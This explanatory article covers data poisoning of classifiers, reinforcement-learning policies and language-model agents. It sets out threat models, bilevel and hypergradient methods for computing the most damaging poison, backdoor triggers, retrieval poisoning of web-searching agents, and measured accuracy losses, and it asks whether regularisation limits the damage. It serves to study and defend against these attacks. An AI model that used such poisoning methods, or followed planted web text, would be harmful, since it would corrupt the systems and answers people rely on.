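# Data poisoning of learned decision-making agents: how much damage small corrupted fractions do, and whether regularisation limits it

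## How an agent learns from data, and what an adversary can change

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of some of a machine-learning model's training data. The adversary adds or alters records, the developer unknowingly trains on them, and the resulting model behaves as the adversary wants. The first known attack, in 2006, misled a program that learned to recognise computer worms from network traffic, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Two years later, another group poisoned a spam filter with junk mail full of words that also occur in legitimate messages, which made the filter reject more legitimate mail.

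A misled spam filter misfiles email, but learned models now also steer robots and run commands on computers, where a corrupted training record can lead to a harmful action. How much harm a small corrupted share of the data can do depends on the kind of model and the adversary's goal. The value of regularisation, the usual technique for keeping a model from over-reacting to its data, depends on the same two things.

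### Training, and three kinds of decision-maker

A training set is a list of records. In supervised learning, the simplest case, each record pairs an input x with a label y: a photograph of a road sign, say, and the word "stop". The model is a function f with adjustable numbers, its parameters θ. A loss function ℓ scores how far the model's output for one record lies from the label, and training searches for the parameters that give the lowest average loss over all n records:

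$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Every record has the same weight in that average, whoever supplied it. The developer then evaluates the model on a test set, a separate collection of records not used in training. A good score is evidence only about how the model handles the kinds of input in the test set.

The road-sign model is a classifier, which means it assigns each input to one of a few classes. It becomes a decision-maker when its output triggers an action, such as when a car brakes because the classifier has labelled an image as a stop sign.

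Other agents directly learn a policy, which is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses an action from what the agent observes. The training data are trajectories, each recording one episode from start to finish as a series of steps called transitions. *Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) describes a transition as the state the agent was in, the action it took, the state that followed and the reward it received. The easiest way to get a policy from these records is imitation, or behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning with states as inputs and recorded actions as labels. It works well only if the recorded actions were good.

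Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the greatest return, meaning the total reward over an episode, and the agent ordinarily finds it by trial and error. Where trial and error is dangerous or expensive, developers use offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from a fixed log without new interaction. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) names healthcare, education and robotics as fields that could benefit. The method can improve on a mediocre log, which imitation cannot be expected to do. But as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, the learner does not know what would have followed from actions that nobody took, and it cannot try them to find out. Offline learning therefore depends heavily on coverage, meaning how well the log contains the states and actions that a good policy would visit. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement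 Learning* (2026), safety depends on coverage too. Thin coverage also helps an adversary. One false record hardly matters if the log shows an action a thousand times in some situation, but it is a third of the evidence if the log shows the action only three times.

Language models learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from very large collections of text. Developers then train them further on chosen examples and on people's comparisons of answers. A model becomes an agent when software carries out what it writes, for instance by opening a web page or running a terminal command. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, point out that each training stage gives an adversary another place to insert data.

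### What counts as poisoning

Poisoning differs from the ordinary mistakes in all large datasets because an adversary picks the errors that do the most harm. Errors from tired annotators and faulty sensors are not chosen for their effect on the model, and many of them cancel out. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, cites work showing that randomly flipped labels can do far less damage than well-chosen flips. A model's tolerance of random noise is therefore weak evidence that it will tolerate poisoning.

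Poisoning also differs from an evasion attack, in which the adversary leaves training alone and alters the finished model's inputs, for example by changing a few pixels of an image until a classifier gets it wrong. The two are easy to confuse with language-model agents, because the same web page can be used to train a model and later be read by an agent as it works. Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy* (2026) describes a Cornell Tech study of agents that search the web and write reports. About 13 words of planted text, in the search snippets that an agent retrieved, put a fictional product into 38% to 51% of its answers. The researchers named their method Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning, but it changes no training data. It stops working once the planted text is removed from the page, whereas a poisoned model keeps what it learned after the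 source is gone.

### The threat model

A threat model states what an adversary can change, what it knows and what it wants. Figures for damage mean little without one.

The most limited adversaries can often change only the labels. They might mark some photographs of stop signs as speed limits without altering the photographs. In other settings somebody else assigns the labels, and the adversary can alter only the inputs. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where anyone may submit a file to a shared platform but antivirus software labels it. Researchers call this clean-label poisoning, since every label is still correct. An adversary with more control can fabricate whole records, such as documents in a language model's training data. In a robot's log, the fabricated data can include false states, actions or rewards, and which of them matters depends on the learner.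 Behaviour cloning ignores rewards, so false rewards don't affect it, but they may lead offline reinforcement learning to favour a bad action.

Experimenters often assume that the adversary knows everything, including the clean training data, the design of the model and the training procedure. This white-box setting is rare in practice, but it shows the worst case. An adversary who knows less can collect similar data, train a stand-in model and design the poison against that. Cinà and colleagues report that such poison often works against the real model too. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) found that attacks which use only the training data, without knowledge of the model or how its developer trains it, were weak and often failed against deep networks. The most damaging attacks choose the poison by solving an optimisation problem with the victim's own training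 nested inside it, and they usually assume a well-informed adversary.

The adversary's aims fall into three groups, which a road-sign classifier can illustrate. In an indiscriminate attack, the adversary wants the classifier to confuse signs of every sort. In a targeted attack, the adversary wants one particular error, such as a misreading of the stop sign at a certain junction, and doesn't mind if everything else works. A backdoor makes the classifier misread any stop sign that carries a chosen signal, called the trigger, and read all others correctly. The first two attacks require access only to the training data, but a backdoor also requires someone to place the trigger in front of the deployed model. Vassilev and colleagues observe that indiscriminate attacks usually lower routine performance figures enough to be noticed. Backdoors are harder to notice because they need not change those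 figures.

### Who is in a position to insert data

Few developers produce all of their own data. A small number of Reddit accounts or Android devices was enough to add records to some models' training sets, according to *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020). Outsiders can also add data through web pages. Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich, quoted in IEEE Spectrum, points out that Wikipedia publishes periodic snapshots of its articles for download, and that a false edit present when a snapshot is taken stays in it even if moderators soon undo the edit on the site. Zhao and colleagues name open datasets and commercial data vendors as further routes for poisoned data. People paid to rate a language model's answers also supply training data, and a dishonest rater could slant it.

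Robots and cars are also exposed once their makers pool logs from many machines or customers, because anyone who operates one machine writes part of the shared log. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar risk in industrial plants, where operators retrain attack detectors on data from daily operation. An intruder who imitates faulty sensors while that data is being collected can train a detector to miss a later attack. Suppliers may have the most power, because a firm that trains a model for a customer, or supplies a ready-made one, can alter its parameters or code directly. The taxonomy classifies this separately as model poisoning.

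In 2026 several public campaigns set out to use this access. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported on a project that began in early January. The project asks website owners to hide links to corrupted data in their pages, so that crawlers gathering training text will collect it. Its stated aim, on its site, is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An insider told *The Register* that the data consist of computer code with logic errors and other bugs, and that the members work for large American AI companies; both claims come from that one source. An essay in Stuff (2026) presented data poisoning as civil disobedience in the tradition of workers who broke machinery.

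The campaigns show that people want to poison commercial models, but their effect is uncertain. Landymore did not know how many sites would join or whether AI companies could filter the material out. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* notes that companies filter and review their data long before training, so the narrower datasets behind hospital or banking systems may be easier to poison. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports the most striking success so far. Members of a Reddit group with 46,000 followers got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to say, falsely, that Donald Trump had died of rabies. But a search summary can draw on pages fetched at that moment, so the episode looks more like the Cornell Tech experiment than like poisoning, and it does not show that any model learned the falsehood in training.

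### How much poison, and how much harm

The poisoning fraction, written ε, is the share of training records that the adversary controls, and it depends on what one counts as a record. In an invented log of 1,000 trajectories from a language-model agent, 990 are ordinary, with 20 transitions each and 100 tokens per transition. The other ten come from an adversary and have 50 transitions each and 400 tokens per transition. The adversary then controls 1% of the trajectories, about 2.5% of the transitions and about 9% of the tokens. If the adversary were limited to 1% of the records, it could insert ten of these long trajectories if one counts trajectories, about four if one counts transitions and only one if one counts tokens. Two experiments that both report "1% poisoned" may therefore involve very different amounts of poisoned data. For language models, the number of poisoned documents may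 matter more than their share, as Anthropic argues in a passage that ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* quotes.

The usual measure of harm to a classifier is test error, the share of test records it gets wrong. Harm to a policy is usually measured by the fall in its return, the total reward it collects. Later rewards are often discounted by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. A fall of 100 points in return means little by itself, because returns are in the tens on some tasks and in the thousands on others, so it helps to know the returns of a policy trained on clean data and of one that acts at random.

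Evaluating a backdoor requires two measures. Clean performance is accuracy or return on ordinary inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered or targeted cases in which the model does what the adversary wanted. A dangerous backdoor scores high on both. The success rate also needs a baseline, because even a clean model sometimes makes the mistake the adversary wants.

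Training usually starts from random parameters and processes the records in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. In reinforcement learning, the returns of those models can differ widely. If clean runs differ from one another by five points, a five-point gap between one clean run and one poisoned run doesn't show that the poisoning did any harm. Careful experimenters therefore repeat the training several times and report the spread.

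### Regularisation, and a reason to doubt it

Regularisation is any term or constraint added to training that discourages extreme solutions. The two classic forms penalise the model's weights w, the parameters that multiply its inputs. L2 regularisation adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the average loss, which shrinks all of them. L1 adds λ times the sum of their absolute values, which tends to set many to exactly zero. The penalty strength λ sets how much the size of the weights counts relative to the fit to the data. Regularisation may limit poisoning by making the learner stable, meaning that its output changes little when a few of its records change, so an adversary who controls only a few records has little influence. To change the model substantially, those records would normally need to make some weights large, which the penalty discourages.

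A small calculation shows the problem with relying on regularisation to limit poisoning. Suppose a model has a single weight and estimates a typical value from 100 records, all equal to 1. With squared error as the loss, the best weight is the mean, 1. If an adversary replaces one record with the value 401, the mean rises to 5. Adding an L2 penalty with λ = 1 halves the estimate in this problem, so the poisoned estimate falls to 2.5, but the clean estimate also falls, to 0.5. The penalty cuts the shift caused by the adversary from 4 to 2 by making the model less responsive to every record. If 401 had been a true and important observation, the penalty would have halved its effect too.

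A penalty on weights depends only on the weights, so it cannot distinguish a bad record from a rare good one. In a log of decisions, the rare good records may be the most valuable. The only recorded recovery from a skid, for example, looks as statistically unusual as a forged record. Zhao and colleagues also note that large networks have enough capacity to memorise poisoned samples with little loss of performance on ordinary ones. If a backdoor needs only a small change in the weights, a penalty on large weights does little to prevent it, and a λ high enough to remove the backdoor might also remove much of what the model legitimately learned.

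## How the strongest attack is computed: a problem inside a problem

An adversary who can add one record to a training set wants the record that does the most harm. Testing candidates one by one is slow, because each test means training the model again, and a record with hundreds of pixels or sensor readings can take far too many values. Researchers therefore write the search as a bilevel optimisation problem, an optimisation problem in which one of the quantities is itself the solution of another. The inner problem is the developer's ordinary training. The outer problem is the adversary's choice of records:

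$$\max_{D_p \in \mathcal{F}} \; L_{\text{out}}\big(D_{\text{val}},\, \hat\theta\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta} \; L_{\text{in}}\big(D_{\text{tr}} \cup D_p,\, \theta\big)$$

Here D_tr is the clean training data and D_p is the poison, and the developer unknowingly trains on both. The set 𝓕 contains every poison the adversary is allowed to use, so it fixes the number of poison records and the values their inputs and labels may take. L_in is the loss the developer minimises, including any penalty on the weights, and θ̂ denotes the trained parameters. L_out is the trained model's loss on D_val, a separate set of clean records. The poison affects L_out only by changing θ̂, so the adversary cannot solve the outer problem without working out which parameters training will produce.

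*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) formulates the attack this way for classifiers with any number of classes. To make the attack targeted, the adversary replaces the true labels in D_val with the wrong labels it wants the classifier to predict, then minimises the loss instead of maximising it.

The formula assumes the white-box setting, which *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) describes as necessary for testing how robust a learner is. If the best possible attack could do only limited damage, every weaker attack would do less, but this reasoning holds only if the calculation finds the best possible attack.

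### The hypergradient

The adversary usually uses gradient ascent, starting with some poison and repeatedly changing it in the direction that raises the clean loss fastest. That direction is the hypergradient, the gradient of the outer objective taken through the training process. To compute it, the adversary needs to know how a slight change in the poison would change θ̂, preferably without retraining for every possible change.

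A property of finished training makes this possible. At the minimum of L_in the slope is zero in every direction, so ∇_θ L_in = 0. After a small change in the poison, training settles at a new minimum, where the slope is zero again. The total change in the slope must therefore be zero. It has two parts, the direct effect of the poison and the effect of the resulting shift in the parameters:

$$M + H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{dp} = 0$$

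In this equation p stands for the adjustable numbers in the poison, and M is the derivative of the slope with respect to them. H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of L_in, which records how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. If H has an inverse, the implicit function theorem gives dθ̂/dp = −H⁻¹M, and the chain rule then yields the hypergradient:

$$\nabla_p L_{\text{out}} = -\,M^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{out}}$$

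M measures how much each poison value changes the gradient of the training loss, H⁻¹ determines how far the parameters move in response, and the last factor measures how much the clean loss changes when they move. An L2 penalty adds 2λ to every diagonal entry of H, so the same change in the gradient moves the parameters less.

### One bad record in a hundred

For example, suppose a model with a single weight w predicts y as w times x and is fitted with no penalty. The 99 clean records all have x = 1 and y = 1. Least squares gives the slope w = Σxy / Σx², which is 1 on the clean data. The adversary adds one record, so ε is 1%, and starts with x = 10 and y = 0. The slope becomes 99/199, or about 0.50.

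If L_in is half the sum of squared errors, H is Σx² = 199 and M is −10 for the poison's label. Raising the label by 1 therefore raises the slope by 10/199, about 0.05. The clean loss grows as w falls below 1, so following the hypergradient lowers the label. If labels may range from −10 to 10, the ascent stops at −10, where w is −1/199, or about −0.005. With one percent of the data poisoned, the model now predicts almost zero where the right answer is 1.

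The result depends heavily on 𝓕. If neither x nor y may exceed 1 in size, the worst single record is x = 1 with y = −1, or x = −1 with y = 1. The poisoning fraction is still 1%, but the slope w only falls to 0.98, a change of 0.02 instead of about 1. Permitted ranges matter as much as the fraction, so a developer can limit the attack before training begins by rejecting or clipping extreme values.

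The same model shows how gradient ascent can miss the worst case. Suppose the poison stays at x = 10 but labels may range from −20 to 20. If the adversary starts at y = 5, the fitted slope is below 1, and following the hypergradient lowers y to −20, where the squared error on the clean records is about 2.27. If the adversary starts at y = 15, the fitted slope is above 1, and following the hypergradient raises y to 20, where the error is about 0.25, a ninth as large. Both end points are local optima, meaning that no small permitted change to y increases the error, but only the first is the worst case for this x.

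### From support vector machines to machine teaching

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) applied this kind of ascent to the support vector machine, a very popular classifier at the time. It separates two classes with the widest possible margin, and only the records on the margin, inside it or on its wrong side determine where the boundary lies. As long as the same records determine the boundary, it shifts smoothly as a poison record moves, so the hypergradient exists and has an explicit formula.

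Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 against 1, with 100 training images. In the runs they show, a single poison image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The search began with a mislabelled copy of an ordinary image, and this random label flip alone raised the error much less. Optimisation also visibly changed the image, straightening the foot of a 7 until it resembled a 1. Results varied a lot between runs, which they attribute to the small samples.

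The experiments on artificial data depended on permitted ranges in the same way as the 99-record example. For the linear version of the classifier, the damage kept growing as the poison record moved further out, so the record had to be confined to a box, and the search ended in a corner of that box.

Three years later the same mathematics appeared in research on teaching. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, defined machine teaching as finding the best training set for a known learner and a chosen target model. An adversary can use the same calculation to lead a learner to a wrong model. Mei and Zhu (2015) made this connection explicit in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*. They wrote attacks on support vector machines, logistic regression and linear regression as bilevel problems and solved them with gradients from the inner problem's optimality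 condition. They were motivated partly by robots, which may learn from surroundings that an adversary controls.

### Why neural networks need truncated training

These methods worked for models with few parameters. With d parameters, the Hessian has d² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of d³ operations. That is trivial for a regression with 50 weights, but for a small network with a million parameters, the Hessian would have a trillion entries and take up about four terabytes.

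One remedy is to avoid writing the table down. The hypergradient requires only the vector v that solves Hv = ∇_θ L_out, and the conjugate gradient method approximates v by repeatedly multiplying H by a vector. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. But the formula still holds only when the slope of L_in is zero, so training has to finish each time the adversary adjusts the poison. For a deep network, that usually takes too much computation.

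The alternative is to stop training after T steps and differentiate the steps themselves. In plain gradient descent with step size η, each step is θ_t = θ_{t−1} − η∇_θ L_in(θ_{t−1}), and the chain rule gives the influence of the poison on it:

$$\frac{d\theta_t}{dp} = (I - \eta H_t)\,\frac{d\theta_{t-1}}{dp} - \eta M_t$$

I is the identity matrix, and H_t and M_t are the earlier quantities evaluated at that step. Reverse-mode differentiation runs the T steps forward, then works back through them from the gradient of the clean loss at the end of training, adding up each step's contribution. Forward-mode differentiation updates dθ_t/dp during training, which avoids the backward pass but repeats the work for every adjustable poison value.

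Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compare how the required computing resources grow, as shown below. P is the number of outer variables, mainly the poison values. T* is the number of steps training takes to converge. κ is the Hessian's condition number, roughly the ratio of the steepest curvature to the flattest.

| Method | Time | Memory | Must training converge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | d³ | d² | Yes |
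| Conjugate gradient | (T* + √κ) · d | P + d | Yes |
| Reverse mode | T · d | P + T · d | No |
| Forward mode | P · T · d | P · d | No |

For a model with a million parameters trained for 1,000 steps, reverse mode stores about a billion numbers, or four gigabytes. If the attacker optimises 100 poison images of 784 pixels each, there are 78,400 outer variables, and forward mode would need more than 300 gigabytes. Reverse mode suits poisoning because there are many outer variables and only one number to maximise.

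Muñoz-González and colleagues removed the need to store the training steps. Their back-gradient method runs the updates in reverse and reconstructs each earlier set of parameters from the later one, if the updates are smooth. It was the first method to compute optimised poison directly against neural networks, without a simpler stand-in model. They took the technique from research on hyperparameter tuning, so defenders can also use it to choose settings such as λ.

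Truncation makes the hypergradient less accurate. In the 99-record example with a step size of 0.001, a calculation truncated to one training step captures 20% of the true effect of the poison's label on the slope. Five steps capture 67% and twenty capture 99%. With one weight, the truncated hypergradient is too small but has the right sign. In a network with many weights, it may also point in the wrong direction. Training settles quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply and slowly where it is flat, so truncation underestimates the effect along the flat directions.

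### Better hypergradients in 2026

*Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (Liao, Dangel and Yu, 2026) shows how much of the measured damage depends on the quality of the hypergradient. The method approximates the Hessian one network layer at a time and writes each layer's block as a product of two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a matrix of a trillion entries with two matrices of a million each, which a computer can invert directly. The approximation ignores interactions between layers but keeps information about curvature that faster shortcuts discard.

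They put it into an attack from 2022 and poisoned 3% of the training data. The loss of accuracy rose from 2.78 to 5.40 percentage points for logistic regression on handwritten digits, and from 1.48 to 3.99 points for a simple network on the same digits. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it rose from 2.04 to 3.44 points. The attacks also ran faster, with the one on the convolutional network taking 6.2 hours instead of 21.5. Flipping labels by a fixed rule lowered that network's accuracy by only 0.17 points.

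Liao and colleagues take the networks' smaller losses as a sign that complex models are less vulnerable. The losses could equally be smaller because hypergradients are less accurate for networks, so the attack may miss poison that would do more harm. The 2022 attack had already made the networks look less vulnerable than they were. Another experiment by Liao and colleagues, which altered training images imperceptibly so that models would learn little from them, also suggests that the bilevel search misses more harmful changes. Their method cut the accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard image network, from 92% to 42% in 3.8 hours, but a simpler method without a bilevel problem cut it to 33% in under half an hour.

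The derivation above also requires a smooth inner problem, but an L1 penalty has a kink at zero and sets many of the weights to exactly that value. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (Solla and Royset, 2026) adds two smoothing terms to the inner problem, computes hypergradients for the smoothed version and gradually shrinks the terms towards zero.

In the poisoning test, the learner was a regression with fixed L1 and L2 penalties and 100 training records. The adversary could alter the labels by a total of about 3% of their magnitude. The attack raised the validation error from 8.48 to about 17, while the most damaging of 2,000 random alterations raised it to 11.3. The faster version of the attack took about three seconds on a laptop. The adversary could change every label slightly, so the 3% measures the total size of the changes, not the fraction of records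 poisoned. The result still shows that a penalised regression can be sensitive to small, well-chosen changes.

### An exact version for logistic regression

All these methods find a local optimum. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) tried to find the worst possible attack and prove that no other attack does more damage. The learner is L2-penalised logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. The adversary adds a fixed number of records whose labels alternate between the two classes. It chooses only the inputs of these records, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, to maximise the total loss on the clean training records.

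The penalty gives the inner problem only one minimum, so training has finished exactly when the slope is zero. The equation that sets the slope to zero can therefore replace the inner problem with no loss of accuracy. The resulting single-level problem is still hard because the equation contains S-shaped functions of the unknown weights and products of unknown weights and unknown poison inputs. A global solver encloses these terms in simpler convex shapes and uses them to compute an upper bound on the adversary's objective. It then divides the ranges of the variables into smaller boxes and repeats the calculation to lower the bound. Loose enclosures give a high bound, so it helps to have fewer of these terms.

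The S-shaped functions go first. For each record i, let u_i be the weighted sum of its inputs, with the sign chosen so that u_i is positive when the record is on the wrong side of the boundary. Its loss is φ(u_i) = log(1 + e^{u_i}), and the slope of that function is the S-curve. The reformulation replaces the slope with a new variable a_i between 0 and 1 and uses a companion function, φ*(a) = a log a + (1 − a) log(1 − a). The gap φ(u) + φ*(a) − au is never negative, and it is zero only when a equals the slope at u. Combined with the optimality condition, a single convex inequality then closes all the gaps at once:

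$$\sum_i \big[\varphi(u_i) + \varphi^{*}(a_i)\big] + 2\lambda \lVert w \rVert_2^2 \le 0$$

The left side is the sum of all the gaps, and no gap can be negative, so the inequality forces every gap to zero. A second substitution, h = ax for each poison record, makes the optimality condition linear. The only difficult terms left are products involving the poison records. The solver also needs a finite range for every variable. With N records in total, the penalty keeps the length of the weight vector below √(N log 2 / 2λ), a limit that disappears without the penalty.

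Costa and colleagues first measured the damage from attacks found by an ordinary local solver, which they started from five random points on each of five random splits of the data, with λ = 1. They set the number of poison records at 5% to 20% of the number of clean ones, which makes ε between about 4.8% and 16.7%. The table gives the average drop in test accuracy, in percentage points, at both ends of that range. The last column comes from a second experiment on one split and shows how far the worst possible training loss might exceed the training loss under the best attack found.

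| Dataset | Accuracy loss, 5% added | Accuracy loss, 20% added | Unresolved gap in loss, 5% added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy (breast cancer) | 1.4 | 9.9 | 62.0% |
| Smarket (share index) | 1.2 | 0.3 | 4.2% |
| fgl (forensic glass) | 1.5 | 17.1 | 9.0% |
| College (type of university) | 14.4 | 18.5 | 23.1% |
| OJ (choice of juice brand) | 3.5 | 9.3 | 19.9% |
| Banknote (counterfeits) | 13.2 | 28.7 | 18.4% |
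| Ionosphere (radar) | 2.7 | 9.9 | 18.3% |
| Spambase (spam) | 26.0 | 26.7 | 6.0% |

The same budget lowered the spam filter's accuracy by 26 points and the cancer classifier's by barely one. The small loss on Smarket is weak evidence of robustness, because the clean model was right only 51% of the time and its accuracy had little room to fall. On Spambase, accuracy stopped falling after 5% poisoning, but by 10% the classifier's predictions had almost no correlation with the correct labels. Most attacks took less than a second to compute, and the slowest, on Spambase, took about a minute.

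These figures depend on the set-up. The attack treats whole-number scores as continuous, so some of the poison records could not exist in reality. This favours the adversary, as does holding λ fixed when a developer might adjust it. But an adversary who could choose the labels might do more damage. It has not been established why the figures differ between datasets. Costa and colleagues suggest that some clean classifiers decide by wider margins and that some respond more strongly to added records, but they did not test either idea.

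For the second experiment, they ran a global solver for an hour on each of 128 combinations of dataset, budget and formulation. None of the runs proved an attack optimal. With the direct formulation, the solver never improved on the ceiling on damage that a short formula gives without any search, leaving gaps of 4.2% to 227% between the best attack found and the ceiling. The new formulation lowered that ceiling in all 32 cases and left gaps of 4.2% to 78.3%. A gap may mean that a more damaging attack exists or only that the ceiling is too high, and the results do not show which. Earlier work by Mei and Zhu on logistic regression did not certify its attacks as optimal either, and a 2025 study of ridge regression (linear regression with an L2 penalty) could solve only toy examples completely.

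A ceiling on the loss also guarantees little about accuracy. Each misclassified record adds at least log 2, about 0.69, to the total loss, so the ceiling limits the number of errors. For Biopsy at the smallest budget, a ceiling of 73.8 allows up to 106 errors among roughly 205 clean training records. For Spambase, the ceiling allows more errors than there are records, so it doesn't rule out any number of errors.

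### Local optima and the limits of "worst case"

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues note that the general problem is strongly NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance in reasonable time. Even when the inner problem has a single minimum, the outer one usually has many local optima. Researchers restart the search from several points and keep the best result, which helps, but a starting point they did not try could still lead to a stronger attack.

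Most published "worst cases" are therefore the worst that one search found. An attack that makes a classifier 26 points worse shows that at least that much damage is possible, but if an attack does only two points of damage, a better search might find more, as it did for the 2022 attack. This matters most in tests of defences, because a penalty changes the problem that the attacker's search has to solve. A smaller measured loss may mean that the model is safer or that the search went badly. Attacks that ignore the developer's response can also overstate the damage, because the developer may choose a stronger penalty once the data are poisoned.

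## How much accuracy classifiers and regression models lose

Adding poison equal to 3% of the clean data has reduced classifiers' accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to 33 percentage points. Differences in how well the adversary chooses the poison explain part of that range, and differences between datasets explain much of the rest. In most of the experiments below, the amount of poison is given as a percentage of the clean records, so 3% poison makes up about 2.9% of the final training set and 100% poison makes up half of it.

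### Random label errors as a baseline

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, measured the effect of careless labelling. They picked 5%, 10% or 20% of the training labels at random and changed each to a random wrong class, which requires no knowledge of the model. For each of two datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), they trained on 8,000 images and tested on 2,000. The random forest in the table combines the votes of 100 decision trees.

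| Data and model | Clean accuracy (%) | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | 90.05 | 87.65 | 85.90 | 83.00 |
| Digits, linear support vector machine | 84.00 | 81.25 | 80.45 | 79.05 |
| Digits, random forest | 94.75 | 94.20 | 94.40 | 94.00 |
| Clothing, logistic regression | 82.95 | 81.05 | 79.75 | 77.95 |
| Clothing, linear support vector machine | 76.65 | 71.50 | 70.05 | 70.65 |
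| Clothing, random forest | 84.55 | 83.85 | 83.95 | 84.35 |

With a fifth of the labels wrong, the linear models lost between five and seven points of accuracy and the forest lost less than one. Khan and Abusaqer used a single random seed, so the smallest differences mean little. The forest's loss of 0.2 points on clothing, for example, amounts to four test images.

An adversary who can change only labels can still choose which ones to change. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) describes an attack that uses the model's gradients to choose a small number of labels to flip, so label-flipping attacks can differ greatly in strength.

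### Early attacks on linear models

In early experiments, deliberately chosen errors seemed far more harmful than random ones. One example is the single-image attack by Biggio and colleagues on a classifier trained on 100 digits. Muñoz-González and colleagues later attacked classifiers trained on 1,000 digits.

The early figures come from small training sets, so they are a poor guide to what the same percentage of poison does to a large dataset. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* reran both attacks on the digits 1 and 7, keeping the poison at 3%, and found that they weakened as the training set grew. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that on the full collection of 1s and 7s, the strongest of four newer attacks raised a support vector machine's error from 1.2% to only 3.6%.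 Small sets are probably more vulnerable because 100 images of 784 pixels each leave the boundary loosely determined, so one record can move it a long way.

### Deep networks lost little at first

Yiwei Lu, Gautam Kamath and Yaoliang Yu wrote that 2022 paper mainly to find out whether indiscriminate attacks work on deep networks. Their adversary knew the training data, the model and the training procedure but could not see the test set. Older attacks computed poison records one at a time, and one of them took 2,153 hours to lower the accuracy of a convolutional network on MNIST by 0.09 points. Lu, Kamath and Yu trained a second network to generate all the poison records at once. With 3% poison, their attack lowered the convolutional network's accuracy from 99.13% to 98.02%. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 94.95% to 89.41%.

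The same fraction of mislabelled images barely reduced accuracy. Relabelling class number y as 10 − y lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 0.01 points and ResNet-18's by 0.16 points. This rule is fixed rather than random and, as written, leaves a 5 labelled as 5, so it may understate the damage label errors can do. Still, two networks lost only 0.1 and 0.07 points when there were as many relabelled digits as clean ones.

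The optimised poison sometimes worked less well when the adversary guessed the wrong model. Poison designed against logistic regression lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 0.27 points, a quarter of the loss from poison designed against that network. But poison designed against the convolutional network lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 3.22 points, slightly more than poison designed against logistic regression did.

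### What fraction puts a bad model within reach

The small losses could mean that deep networks resist poisoning or that the attack was poor. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, found signs of both. They first made a bad model directly, by altering the weights of a trained one, and then asked how much poison would lead ordinary training to the same weights w. Training can settle at w only if the average gradient there is zero, so the poison has to cancel the pull of the clean data:

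$$g_{\text{clean}}(w) + \varepsilon\, g_{\text{poison}}(w) = 0$$

Here ε is the number of poison records divided by the number of clean ones, and each g is an average gradient of the loss at w.

If the data values are unbounded, an adversary can make one record's gradient in least-squares regression as large as they like, so any corrupted fraction is enough. In the earlier 99-record example, adding one record with x = 1 and y = −599 changes the slope from 1 to −5, and choosing a different y could produce any other slope. Lu and colleagues note that a penalty on the weights does not change this.

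In logistic regression, each poison record has a limited effect on whether training produces the adversary's target weights. Scaling up those weights lowers the loss on a poison record that the target model classifies correctly, but if the margin is wide, the record has almost no gradient. For a margin of t, the loss falls at a rate of t/(1 + eᵗ), which never exceeds about 0.28. If the target is bad, scaling up its weights usually raises the loss on the clean data, and the poison must offset that rise. Dividing the rate of the rise by 0.28 gives the minimum ratio of poison to clean records. If the rate is 0.14, the adversary needs at least half as many poison records as clean ones, however the poison is chosen. On a small artificial dataset, Lu and colleagues' attack cut accuracy from 100% to zero only once the poison fraction passed this threshold.

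For the paper's image models, the thresholds ranged from 0.98 to 2.48 times the number of clean records. These are estimates because, with more than two classes, the minimum that the theory guarantees is several times lower. An attack can do harm with far fewer poisoned records than it needs to reproduce its target exactly. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, to the paper's attack, gradient canceling. TinyImageNet is a collection of 100,000 small photographs.

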